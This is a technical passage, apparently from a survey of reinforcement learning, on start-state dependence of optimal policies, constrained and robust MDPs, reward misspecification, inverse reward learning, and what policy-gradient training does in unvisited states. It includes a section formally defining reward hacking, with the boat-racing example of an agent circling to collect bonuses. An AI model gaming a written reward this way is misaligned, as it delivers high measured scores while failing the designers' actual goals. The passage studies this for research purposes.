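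Hardware faults can also change which action is best. If the robot's reverse gear fails, "back off" no longer works at Ledge, and the careful policy may be as dangerous there as the reckless one. Even a policy that was optimal in every state of the original process is not guaranteed to be optimal after the fault. Witty and colleagues treat changed transitions as a separate problem, transfer learning, in which an agent must adapt what it learned to a new task.

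A proof that a state is unreachable holds only under its assumptions about starting states and transitions. In the savings example, the limit of 40 depends on the highest return and the highest income. If the highest return were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the limit would double to 80. An inheritance of 100 would take the household past either limit in one step.

### When a gap in an unreachable state costs nothing

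An unreachable state has no effect on J, so a developer might reasonably object to spending effort on better behaviour there. Boutilier and colleagues say that choosing actions for states that can never occur is potentially wasted effort. Weltevrede and colleagues say that if an agent will only ever face its training task and has already found an optimal policy, learning to act well in other states may use up capacity that the network needs for the states it visits.

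Some planners save this effort. Murphy describes real-time dynamic programming, which updates values only in the states the agent passes through and produces a partial policy covering the reachable states. The policy has no action for any other state, so a developer can make the system stop or call for help there. A neural network, by contrast, returns an action for every input, including those from states that training never covered.

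The objection is right if the agent is used with the same starting states and transitions as in the analysis. This is most plausible when physics makes the state unreachable, as with the car at the left edge of its track. It is much less plausible when only a locked door, a software limit or a rule that operators follow keeps the agent from reaching the state, since any of these can change without anyone retraining the agent.

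If the analysis wrongly rules out a state, the average loss depends on how often the agent ends up there and on the size of the gap in that state. If someone sets the reckless robot down at Ledge once in 10,000 episodes, the average loss is about 0.01 per episode, compared with a normal return of 9. This may be too little to justify retraining, provided that the reward of −100 accounts for all the harm the fall causes. If it leaves out an injury to someone below, the real loss is larger.

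The objection is weaker for off-policy states, because the agent can enter them without any change to the starting states or transitions. For example, one wrong action at Dock puts the robot on Ledge.

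## Checking whether one policy can be best from every start

A developer who rejects the reckless policy in the Dock example gives up nothing, because the careful policy earns the same from Dock and more from Ledge. A finite process with discounting always has a policy that is best from every state, as long as the transition probabilities are known and nothing restricts the policy. When one of these conditions fails, there may be no such policy. Doing better in one state can then mean doing worse in another, and the trade-off depends on the start distribution μ. The policy that is best on average may even fall short in a state that the agent visits often.

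### States that the policy cannot treat differently

Suppose each episode starts in state x or state y and ends after one action. At x, the reward is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and at y the rewards are reversed. The agent's camera shows the same picture in both states, so its policy must be the same in both. If 70% of episodes start at x, "always left" has an average reward of 0.7 and "always right" has 0.3. The best deterministic policy on average is therefore "always left", although it gets no reward in the 30% of episodes that start at y.

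Choosing at random does not raise the average. A policy that goes left with probability p has value p at x and 1 − p at y, so its average is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1. Tossing a coin would give a value of 0.5 from either start but lower the average from 0.7 to 0.5. Starting some episodes in every state does not help either, because both states already have positive weight, and changing the weights only changes which state has the low value.

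This is a case of partial observability, in which the agent's observations do not fully reveal the state. Adding a sensor may solve the problem, and adding memory may solve it if the agent saw something earlier that distinguishes x from y.

Planners sometimes simplify a problem by deliberately treating several states as one. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025), an attacker merges states into a "superstate" and must act the same way throughout it. The best action there is a compromise among the merged states, weighted by the discounted time spent in each. These weights depend on the start distribution, so the paper solves the attacker's problem separately for each starting state.

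A neural network with too few parameters can have the same problem even when its inputs differ. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (Mambelli, Bongers and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states and a restricted set of policies, where each state has a different best policy. This matters when developers train on recordings of another policy, because some methods average V over the recorded states instead of the starting states. The policy in a restricted set that is best on the recorded states may not be best from the real starts.

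### Early states at the expense of later ones

The conflict Thomas and colleagues describe between return from the start and return from later states can arise within a single episode. Suppose every episode now starts at x and then moves to y, whatever the agent does. The two states still look alike, "right" now gives a reward of 1.5 at y, and γ is ½. From the start, "always left" has a return of 1, all of it from x, and "always right" has a return of ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. J is therefore higher for "always left", even though that policy misses the reward of 1.5 at y.

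The alternative from Thomas and colleagues is to average V over the visited states, which gives every step equal weight. In the example, "always left" has value 1 at x and 0 at y, an average of 0.5. "Always right" has values 0.75 and 1.5, an average of 1.125, so it now has the higher average.

Thomas and colleagues concede that their objective sometimes "prescribes unreasonable behavior". For example, suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait one step and then collect it. With γ = 0.9 and a horizon of two steps, collecting at once scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, while waiting scores (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95. Waiting scores higher because the objective counts the same reward at both steps.

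They also succeeded only with simple training algorithms, and it is unclear how to adapt the usual methods of reducing noise in gradient estimates. But common practice does not follow J exactly either, since most policy-gradient programs leave out the factor γᵗ that reduces the weight of later states, because including it gives poor results. According to Thomas and colleagues, the resulting update reflects how the parameters change the values of visited states, but not how they change which states the agent visits.

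### Limits on expected cost

Developers often maximise reward subject to a limit on another quantity, such as energy use or time spent in danger. If the limit applies to the expected value of that quantity, there may be no policy that is best for every start distribution, even when the agent sees the state perfectly.

Suppose again that episodes start at x or y and end after one action. The risky action has a cost of 1 and gives a reward of 4 at x or 2 at y. The safe action has no cost or reward. The expected cost may not exceed 0.5. If half the episodes start in each state, the best policy takes the risky action only at x, which reaches the cost limit and gives an average reward of 2. But when the episode starts at x, this policy has a cost of 1, twice the limit. When it starts at y, the policy gets no reward, although taking the risky action half the time would give an expected reward of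 1 and stay within the limit.

| Share of episodes starting at x | Chance of taking the risk at x | Chance of taking the risk at y | Highest J within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | ½ | 1 |
| ¼ | 1 | ⅓ | 1.5 |
| ½ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ¾ | ⅔ | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | ½ | any | 2 |

Taking the risk half the time in both states is best when starting from x alone or from y alone. But when both starts are equally likely, this policy's expected reward is only 1.5, because it uses part of the cost limit at y, where the risk yields less reward. So with a cost limit, a policy that is best from every single state is no longer guaranteed to be best for every start distribution.

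The best policy may also have to randomise, as it does in most rows of the table. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives another two-state example, in which the best policy randomises for almost every start distribution and changes with that distribution.

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that such limits can produce a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through the example. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over runs. Half the runs enter a region where the agent has no choices, earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. The other half reach a state where the agent chooses between $10 and $20 per step. With the $20 option, it spends 10%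 of its time in bad states. That would make the average (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the agent has to take the $10 option. An agent that started in the choice state could take the $20 option, because 10% is within the limit.

Chong and colleagues show that the policy is still optimal in the choice state if one replaces the original limit with what remains of it after accounting for the other runs. Here that is 5%, since (20% + 5%)/2 = 12.5%. They doubt this would satisfy Haviv, because the bad region still restricts what the agent may do in the choice state, even though the agent can no longer enter that region from there.

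The remaining limit can also be far too loose. In another example from Chong and colleagues, someone wants to be broke at most 30% of the time. If they do not win the lottery and do not buy a yacht, they are broke 20% of the time. Suppose the chance of winning is 1%. If a winner squandered everything and was always broke, the average would be 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 100% = 20.8%, which is still within the limit. The optimal policy is therefore to squander the winnings, because that is more enjoyable. A limit on expected cost can allow almost any behavior in a sufficiently rare state, which is a serious weakness if the limit is meant to ensure safety.

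Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, found the same effect in a simulated pendulum that a motor must hold upright above water. They limited the expected energy use and the expected time under water. They then computed the best policies for starts near the top, starts near the bottom and evenly spread starts, and tested each policy on 100 random start distributions. The policy for starts near the top met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best return on 33% of these distributions, compared with 1% for the policy for starts near the bottom and 51% for the policy for evenly spread starts. When the policy for starts near the top failed, it usually used too much torque. Balancing from the top takes little torque, so that policy could use a lot in other states and still meet its limit on average.

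Haviv recommended applying the limit to every run instead of the average. This would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money. But in his own example, no policy could meet the limit, because half the runs enter the region with 20% bad states. Chong and colleagues suggested limiting only the consequences of the agent's decisions. The region where the agent has no choices would then have no limit, and the $20 option would be allowed and best from both starts.

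Another approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. This gives an ordinary process, which has a uniformly optimal policy. In the example with x and y, a penalty of 3 makes the risk worth 4 − 3 = 1 at x and 2 − 3 = −1 at y, so taking it only at x is best from every start. However, a fixed penalty does not guarantee any particular limit on cost.

Lagrange multipliers also help to estimate how much a policy loses when the starts change. Tercan and Ozay prove that the multiplier found for one start distribution gives an upper bound on the best return for any other. The bound is the highest average reward after penalties under the new distribution, plus the multiplier times the limit. When the starts in the example are equally likely, one valid multiplier is 2. Starting at y, the best reward after penalties is 0, so no policy within the limit can get more than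 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. The policy that takes the risk only at x gets 0 from y, so it loses at most 1, and its actual loss is 1. On 100 random processes, the median error of this bound was about 0.3% of the true best return, even for very different start distributions.

### Uncertain transitions with a common cause

If the transition probabilities are uncertain, a developer can list the possibilities and judge each policy by its lowest J over all of them. This robust problem may also have no uniformly optimal policy. In an example from Grand-Clément, an unknown number p, between 0 and 1, affects two states. In state 1, the best action earns 1 − p on average. In state 2, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0 or a gamble that wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise. Only the first reward counts.

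An agent that always starts in state 2 should never gamble, because p might be 0. If half the episodes start in each state, never gambling earns (1 − p)/2, which is 0 in the worst case. Gambling half the time earns (1 − p)/2 + (2p − 1)/4 = ¼, whatever p is. The gamble yields the most when p is high, which offsets the low reward from state 1. An agent that always starts in state 2 has no such loss to offset, so no policy is best for both start distributions.

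The insurance works only because the same p applies in both states. Grand-Clément calls a set of possible transition probabilities rectangular by state if the possibilities in each state do not depend on the actual probabilities in the others. If p in state 1 and q in state 2 can each be anything from 0 to 1, the possible pairs fill a square. If p and q must be equal, only the diagonal of the square is possible, and the set is not rectangular. With the full square, the worst case is p = 1 and q = 0, and the policy of never gambling is best from every start.

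Grand-Clément proves that a uniformly optimal policy exists if the set of possibilities is rectangular by state, closed and convex (any mixture of two possibilities is also a possibility). This policy depends only on the current state, but may have to randomise. If the possibilities are also independent for each action, the set doesn't have to be convex and the policy can be deterministic. Conversely, if a closed, convex set is not rectangular by state, and there are at least two states and two actions, for some choice of rewards and discount factor no uniformly optimal policy exists, though one may exist for other rewards.

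Separate estimation errors in each state give a rectangular set, but a common cause such as unknown floor friction usually does not. A developer could treat friction as a separate unknown in every state to make a uniformly optimal policy possible, but the policy would then guard against combinations of friction values that cannot occur. In the example, this lowers the guaranteed average from ¼ to 0.

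### Long-run average reward

For systems that run indefinitely, developers sometimes maximise the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted return. A policy can then have the best possible average from every start and still act badly in some states.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes recurrent states, which the agent revisits forever, from transient states, which it eventually leaves for good. Rewards in transient states do not affect the long-run average, because the agent collects them only finitely often. If a policy leads to the same group of recurrent states from every start, its average reward does not depend on the start.

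Suppose a robot starts in a yard, leaves on its first step and then earns 1 per step in a warehouse forever. It can leave through a gate for a reward of 0 or crash through a fence for a reward of −100. After 1,000 steps, its average reward is 0.999 if it used the gate and 0.899 if it crashed. After a million steps, both averages are above 0.9998, and in the limit both are 1. The average-reward criterion therefore ranks the two choices equally, even if every run starts in the yard. If the crash destroyed the robot, its long-run average would be 0, so the criterion does penalise mistakes that permanently reduce the reward.

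Stricter criteria also count losses that happen only once. One family, which Dewanto and Gallagher attribute to Veinott, requires an optimal policy π* to satisfy

lim (γ → 1) of [V(s) under π* − V(s) under π] / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0

for every state s and every policy π. When n is −1, the criterion multiplies any difference in value by 1 − γ. The loss of 100 from crashing shrinks to zero, so crashing counts as optimal. When n is 0, the loss stays at 100 and crashing fails. Larger values of n are stricter still. The strictest version is Blackwell optimality, under which a policy must have the best discounted return from every state for all γ above some threshold. Every finite process has such a policy.

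### A short checklist

1. Look for states that need different actions but that the policy cannot treat differently. The cause may be identical observations or a network that is too small. If so, the best policy depends on μ, and frequently visited states may have gaps.
2. Check whether any cost limit applies to an average over episodes. If so, calculate the policy's expected cost from each start separately, including rare ones.
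3. If the developer judges policies by their worst case over uncertain transitions, ask whether one unknown affects several states. If it does, a uniformly optimal policy may not exist.
4. If the score is a long-run average, add up the one-off losses that the policy accepts before it settles into its routine.
5. If none of these applies and the process is finite with discounting, a uniformly optimal policy exists. A μ-optimal policy can then have gaps only in states it does not visit.

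## Writing a reward when only some states will be visited

So far, we have assumed that the reward correctly describes what the designer wants. But designers make mistakes when writing rewards, and they often look for those mistakes by watching the trained agent. If the agent behaves well from the usual starts, designers learn very little about the rewards in states it doesn't visit.

Suppose the designer of the Dock robot writes r instead of the true reward of −100 for "drive on" at Ledge, and gets every other reward right. Under the written reward, Ledge is worth 5 or r, whichever is larger, so moving there from Dock is worth 4.5 or 0.9r. Moving to Corridor is still worth 9, so the robot heads for Ledge only if r is above 10.

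| Written reward r | What μ-optimal policies do from Dock | What a uniformly optimal policy does at Ledge | True J | Does the error show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 5 | move to Corridor and go | backs off | 9 | no |
| between 5 and 10 | move to Corridor and go | drives on | 9 | no |
| above 10 | move to Ledge and drive on | drives on | −90 | yes |

If a reward error makes a region attractive, optimisation exposes it, because the agent goes there to collect the reward. The error stays hidden if the reward is overstated by too little to attract the agent, or understated in a region the agent already avoids. If the designer had written −1,000 for "back off", nobody watching the robot start from Dock would notice.

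The farther a state is from the agent's route, the more its reward can be overstated before the agent goes there. If Ledge were ten moves farther away, the robot would go there only if r exceeded 10/0.9¹⁰, or about 28.7.

Errors on the best route can also be hard to see. If the designer wrote 3 instead of 10 for "go" at Corridor and got the rest right, the robot would move to Ledge and back off. Its return would be 4.5 under both the written and the true reward, so comparing the two would not expose the error, even though a return of 9 is possible under the true reward.

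### Correcting a reward until the behaviour looks right

Suppose the designer first sets r = 12, and the robot drives off the ledge in a simulator. The designer subtracts 4, sees the robot correctly move to Corridor, and stops adjusting the reward. But r is now 8, which is still 108 too high. A designer who corrects rewards this way stops once the agent no longer visits the state, even if the reward there is still wrong.

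With r at 8, a policy that is uniformly optimal for the written reward must drive on at Ledge, but a μ-optimal policy may either drive on or back off. A developer who runs value iteration on this reward will therefore get a robot that drives off if someone sets it down at Ledge, while one who maximises only J may get a robot that backs off. If r were below 5, value iteration would guarantee that the robot backs off. Uniform optimality makes a policy safe in a given state only if the written reward ranks the actions there correctly, so it gives no assurance in states where nobody has checked that ranking.

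### Changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour the same

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which changes to a reward have no effect on how J ranks policies. They let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. Three kinds of change preserve the ranking:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
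- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state;
- redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps their average the same.

Shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s) under every policy, so J falls by the average of Φ over the starting states. Shaping leaves J unchanged if that average is zero, and redistribution never changes J.

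Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other. They assume that every state is reachable. Under that assumption, two rewards that give the same ranking for one start distribution do so for all of them. Redistribution allows any reward on a transition with probability zero, since that reward does not affect the average.

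The full ranking contains a lot of information because it includes policies that go to Ledge. When r changes from −100 to 8, the policy of moving to Ledge and driving on rises from last place to second.

The optimal policies contain less information. To change a reward without changing them, choose any new value v(s) for each state and any rewards that satisfy

E[ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ] ≤ v(s)

with equality exactly when a was already a best action in s. The best actions then still reach the value of the state, and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. At Ledge, the reward for "drive on" can be anything below the reward for "back off".

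This result holds only if "optimal" means uniformly optimal, or optimal in every state, which is how Skalse and Abate use the word. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) states essentially the same theorem but defines an optimal policy as one that maximises J, which makes the theorem false. The Dock example is a counterexample. The rewards with r = −100 and r = 8 have exactly the same μ-optimal policies, yet no permitted change turns one into the other, because the best action at Ledge differs.

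### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Instead of writing a reward, a developer can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer one from the behaviour of a person or another agent. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that fit the data. If the developer assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, this set contains every reward under which the demonstrator achieves the highest possible J. Optimal here means μ-optimal, with a single starting state.

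Suppose a demonstrator always moves from Dock to Corridor and chooses "go". If the moves carry no reward, this behaviour fits any rewards in which "go" is worth at least as much as each of the other three final actions. The demonstrations set an upper limit on the two rewards at Ledge but no lower limit, and they do not show which is higher.

If moves can have rewards too, the upper limit disappears. "Drive on" could be worth 1,000 if moving from Dock to Ledge had a reward of −900, because the move would be worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, still less than 9. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for a demonstrator who maximises J and uses every best action in the states it visits. Rewards elsewhere can vary freely, as long as the rewards for leaving the visited states are low enough that the demonstrator has no reason to leave.

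The table compares what three kinds of information reveal in the Dock example.

| Information | About "drive on" at Ledge | About Stairwell, which no policy can reach | About transitions with probability zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking of all policies by J | how bad it is compared with other outcomes | nothing | nothing |
| The best actions in every state | that backing off is better | which actions are best | nothing |
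| Episodes of an optimal demonstrator from Dock | that it does not justify the trip | nothing | nothing |

Learning algorithms have to fill these gaps. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, describe leading methods that alternate between training a policy on the current reward and penalising states that the demonstrator did not visit. This penalty would keep the robot away from Ledge but would not help a robot already there choose between backing off and driving on.

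Jarboui and Perchet address a different weakness. Discounting gives late states little weight when the learner is compared with the demonstrator. With γ = 0.9, a state 50 steps into an episode has a weight of about 0.005. Their method gives later states more weight and performed better than existing methods on several simulated control tasks, but it still compares only the states that the demonstrator and the learner visit.

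A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward. Many methods assume that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), so better actions are more likely but every action is possible. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited demonstrations of this kind determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution and arbitrary changes in unreachable states.

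But real data are limited. With β = 1, the demonstrator would move to Ledge in about 1.1% of episodes, often enough for an observer to learn that it backs off there. Once there, it would drive on with probability about e⁻¹⁰⁵, so the observer could not learn from any practical number of demonstrations whether the penalty for driving on is 50 or 100.

A learned reward can also fail when the transition probabilities change. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability, and the learned rewards for landing there are +1,000 and −1,000. The action's average reward in training is 0. If the probabilities become 51% and 49%, the average rises to 20. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the original data perfectly can have any expected value in the new environment. Skalse and Abate prove a related result for changes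 in the discount factor.

These results describe the worst reward that fits the data, and a particular algorithm may choose a better one. The result for changed transitions also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. A developer can rule out this kind of cancellation by allowing rewards to depend only on the state and action.

### How the definition of reward hacking depends on J

Reward hacking is the usual name for what happens when an agent earns a high written reward in a way that the designer did not want. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

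J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the return under the written reward and J₂ is the return under the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises J₁ and lowers J₂.

With r = 8, the written and true rewards in the Dock example are hackable relative to the set of all policies. A robot that moves to Ledge and backs off has a return of 4.5 under both rewards. If it drives on instead, its written return rises to 7.2 and its true return falls to −90. Checking for hackability therefore reveals the error in the written reward, even though every μ-optimal policy for that reward earns a true return of 9.

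Whether a pair of rewards is hackable depends on the policy set. If the set contains only policies that always move to Corridor, J is the same under both rewards for every value of r, so the pair is unhackable. The careful and the reckless policy both belong to this set. A developer could prove that a reward is unhackable for all the policies that training is likely to produce, and one of those policies could still drive the robot off when someone sets it down at Ledge. An error in an unreachable state such as Stairwell cannot make a pair hackable, and Skalse and colleagues assume that no such states exist.

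The requirement is extremely strict for the set of all policies, including those that randomise. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same J. If r is −1, the written reward ranks the deterministic policies correctly, but it fails for a robot that goes to Ledge and tosses a coin to choose between the two actions there. That robot's written return is 1.8 and its true return is −42.75, so the written reward wrongly ranks it above a robot that stops at Corridor and earns 0.

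More rewards can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each room is truly worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. They worry less about complex behaviour that has a low written reward and a high true reward, because an agent maximising the written reward is unlikely to discover it. They also mention a different standard, which requires a policy's true value to be close to the best possible in every state, and note that neither standard implies the other.

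Two later papers use narrower comparisons that don't count what a policy would do in a state it never enters. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition "clearly too restrictive" and informally describes reward hacking as optimising a written reward and ending up with a low true J. By that description, r = 12 leads to reward hacking from Dock and r = 8 does not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the 2022 definition but applies it only to a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward.

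### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers an early remedy. It treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. Its main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce truly good behaviour in that training environment.

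In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the types of terrain a robot crosses. The probability that the true weights are w, given the written reward, is

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ) / Z(w)

Here φ is the average feature count of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well behaviour from other possible written rewards would score under w. A candidate reward is therefore likely if the training behaviour scores well under it compared with the behaviour the designer could have obtained by writing a different reward.

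For the Dock robot, the same behaviour is best from Dock whether the true value of "drive on" is −100, −1 or 3. If these values were about equally likely beforehand, they remain so under the method. A true value of 50 is much less likely, because a competent designer would then have written a reward that sent the robot to Ledge.

Uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward over all the candidates is the same as maximising their average, which ignores how much they differ. They instead sample candidate rewards and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across the samples. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than choosing one worst candidate for the whole route, probably because no single sample had to assign a low reward to every type of terrain.

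They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer wanted the robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

- The robot had a feature for lava, but its weight had no effect in training.
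- Two sensors agreed in training, but in the test one of them read lava as grass and the other read it as the target.
- The robot saw 50 numbers for each square instead of terrain labels, and a linear model fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target supplied the written reward.
- A classifier that knew only those three types first labelled each square, and the reward depended on the label.

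A robot that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava. The cautious robot avoided it reliably in the first two versions and did about as well in the third, although nobody had given it a way to recognise lava. The fourth version was much harder for every method because the classifier could label lava as the target before the robot evaluated the route.

One limit of the method is that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, as well as those that are bad. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the available features and that designers make simple, unsystematic errors. It must solve a planning problem many times to estimate the probabilities. At Ledge, the training behaviour did not test the reward for "back off" either. Caution would keep the robot from going there, but it would not help a robot already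 there choose what to do unless some features linked Ledge to familiar states.

More evidence from the designer can close this gap. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards into one estimate. If one environment began at Ledge, the designer would need to set r below 5 there to make the robot back off. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system also proposes environments that could expose errors before deployment.

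*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the written reward does not depend on the environment. This assumption fits a designer who writes a reward without testing it, but not one who keeps correcting the reward until the agent behaves well. Inverse Reward Design is most useful in the second case.

Cautious planning still works much the same way. In a small grid-world test, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave the learner accurate rewards for every tile but one. When the agent planned with the average estimated reward, it crossed the unknown tile, because crossing had a value of 8.0 and going around had a value of 5.2. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations from each estimated reward, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the agent went around.

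Lazzati and Metelli choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set of rewards, which doesn't require probabilities for the candidate rewards. They use that loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. So far their algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another, but the measure applies to other tasks too.

Suppose the demonstrations from Dock, together with known limits on the rewards, show only that each action at Ledge is worth between −100 and 10. A robot that starts at Dock can copy the demonstrator and lose nothing. A robot that starts at Ledge could lose 110 by choosing either action. The best it can do is toss a coin, which limits its worst expected loss to 55. More demonstrations from Dock would not reduce this loss, but a single demonstration by an optimal demonstrator starting at Ledge would reduce it to zero.

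## What training produces in states the objective ignores

When several policies have the highest J, the training method determines which one a developer gets. As Grand-Clément notes, most of the classical algorithms that solve the Bellman equation, such as value iteration, return uniformly optimal policies, which is more than the objective requires. In the Dock example, value iteration always returns the careful policy. Policy-gradient training isn't guaranteed to return a uniformly optimal policy.

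### A policy stored as a table

The simplest policy-gradient method keeps one number θ(s, a) for each action in each state. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, with π(a | s) proportional to exp θ(s, a). Each update changes θ(s, a) in proportion to

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) × d(s) × π(a | s) × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

Training makes an action more likely in a state s if it is better than the policy's average there, and the change is proportional to d(s), the discounted time the policy spends in s. If d(s) is zero, training leaves the policy at s unchanged. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many current methods are based on the same average over visited states, including PPO, which trained most of the game-playing agents described below.

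Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, describe a decision process in which the agent never leaves its starting state. If the starting distribution μ gives a state zero probability, training can settle on a policy that is not optimal there. They count this as a failure because they use "optimal" to mean optimal in every state, although the policy still has the highest possible J.

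In the Dock example, the softmax never makes the probability of moving to Ledge exactly zero, so Ledge keeps some weight throughout training. What the robot learns at Ledge depends on how often it goes there before it learns to stay away. Suppose it starts by choosing each action with probability one half in every state. The first updates at Ledge are as large as those at Dock, so the robot learns to back off at Ledge while it learns to avoid going there. With exact gradients and small steps, its chance of driving on has fallen to about 1.6% by the time it moves to Ledge in one episode in 1,000. Learning at Ledge then nearly stops, and the chance of driving on is still about 0.5% when visits have fallen to one episode in a million.

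Suppose the developer starts from a policy that already moves to Corridor in all but one episode in a million, but chooses between two actions at Ledge with equal probability. The first update at Ledge is 500,000 times smaller than in the previous training run. After any practical amount of training, the robot still chooses at random there, and its gap at Ledge is about 52. Both training runs end with J close to 9.

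Developers often use entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the policy random. Mei and colleagues show that the update with this bonus still contains the factor d(s), so the bonus does nothing in a state that no policy can reach. It can help in off-policy states, because it keeps the agent visiting them. With a bonus of weight 1, the robot would keep moving to Ledge in about 1.1% of episodes and would learn to back off, but J would be about 0.05 lower.

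Initial behaviour also matters in states the agent does visit, but there the effect wears off. Mei and colleagues trained a policy to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy initially chose the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1% of the time, it was close to optimal after 100 updates. When these two probabilities were swapped, it first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to recover.

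Mei and colleagues prove that if μ gives every state some weight, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates, though the constant can be very large when some starts are rare. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a process in which training takes exponentially long even though the initial policy is reasonable and the starts are spread well enough to make exploration easy.

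The natural policy gradient is a variant of the policy gradient method that rescales the updates. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when the policy is stored as a table and the gradients are exact, how fast this variant converges does not depend on how well the starting states cover the other states. In practice, a developer still needs visits to a state to estimate which actions are better there.

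### A network that shares parameters between states

A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update from one state also changes the policy in others. In an unvisited state, the policy therefore follows whatever the network learned elsewhere instead of keeping its initial behaviour.

*Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a small policy that shares parameters across two contexts, each with a different best action. If both contexts are equally common in training, the policy learns both actions. If context 1 is much more common, the policy first learns a general preference for action 1, the best action in context 1, and takes it in both contexts for a long time before learning the right action in context 2. Late in training, the time it needs to reach a given level of confidence in that action is inversely proportional to context 2's share of the training, so it takes 50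 times as long with a share of 1% as with a share of 50%.

When context 2 has a share of zero, training under the same equations keeps raising the policy's probability of taking action 1 there, even though action 1 is wrong in that context. A tabular policy would have stayed the same in context 2. Sharing parameters can therefore make behaviour in an unvisited state worse than it would be without training, or much better.

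### Linear control

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study when it gets better, in a setting simple enough for proofs. The state x is a list of D numbers, and the controller should bring all of them to zero. At each step, the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the control u. The controller is linear, u = Kx, with the matrix K learned in training. The loss for an episode is the squared length of the state, summed over the start and the next H steps. The loss doesn't penalize controls, and they can push the state in any direction, so the best controller brings the state to zero in one step, meaning (A + BK)x = 0.

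Training uses a few starting states that do not cover all D directions. A controller has the lowest possible training cost if it sends each of those starts to zero in one step. The state then stays at zero, so what K does in the remaining directions does not affect the cost.

Suppose D is 2, A and B leave their inputs unchanged, and every training episode starts at (1, 0). To be μ-optimal, K must turn (1, 0) into (−1, 0), but it may turn (0, 1) into any pair of numbers. Infinitely many controllers meet this condition, but only the one that turns (0, 1) into (0, −1) is uniformly optimal.

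Razin and colleagues measure in two ways how well a controller extrapolates, that is, how well it handles starts in the directions that the training starts leave out:

- The optimality measure is the average squared length of the state one step after such a start.
- The cost measure is the average cost of whole episodes from such starts, minus the lowest possible cost. In other words, it is the average gap.

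Each measure is divided by its value for a baseline controller, which is optimal from the training starts and applies no control in the other directions. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

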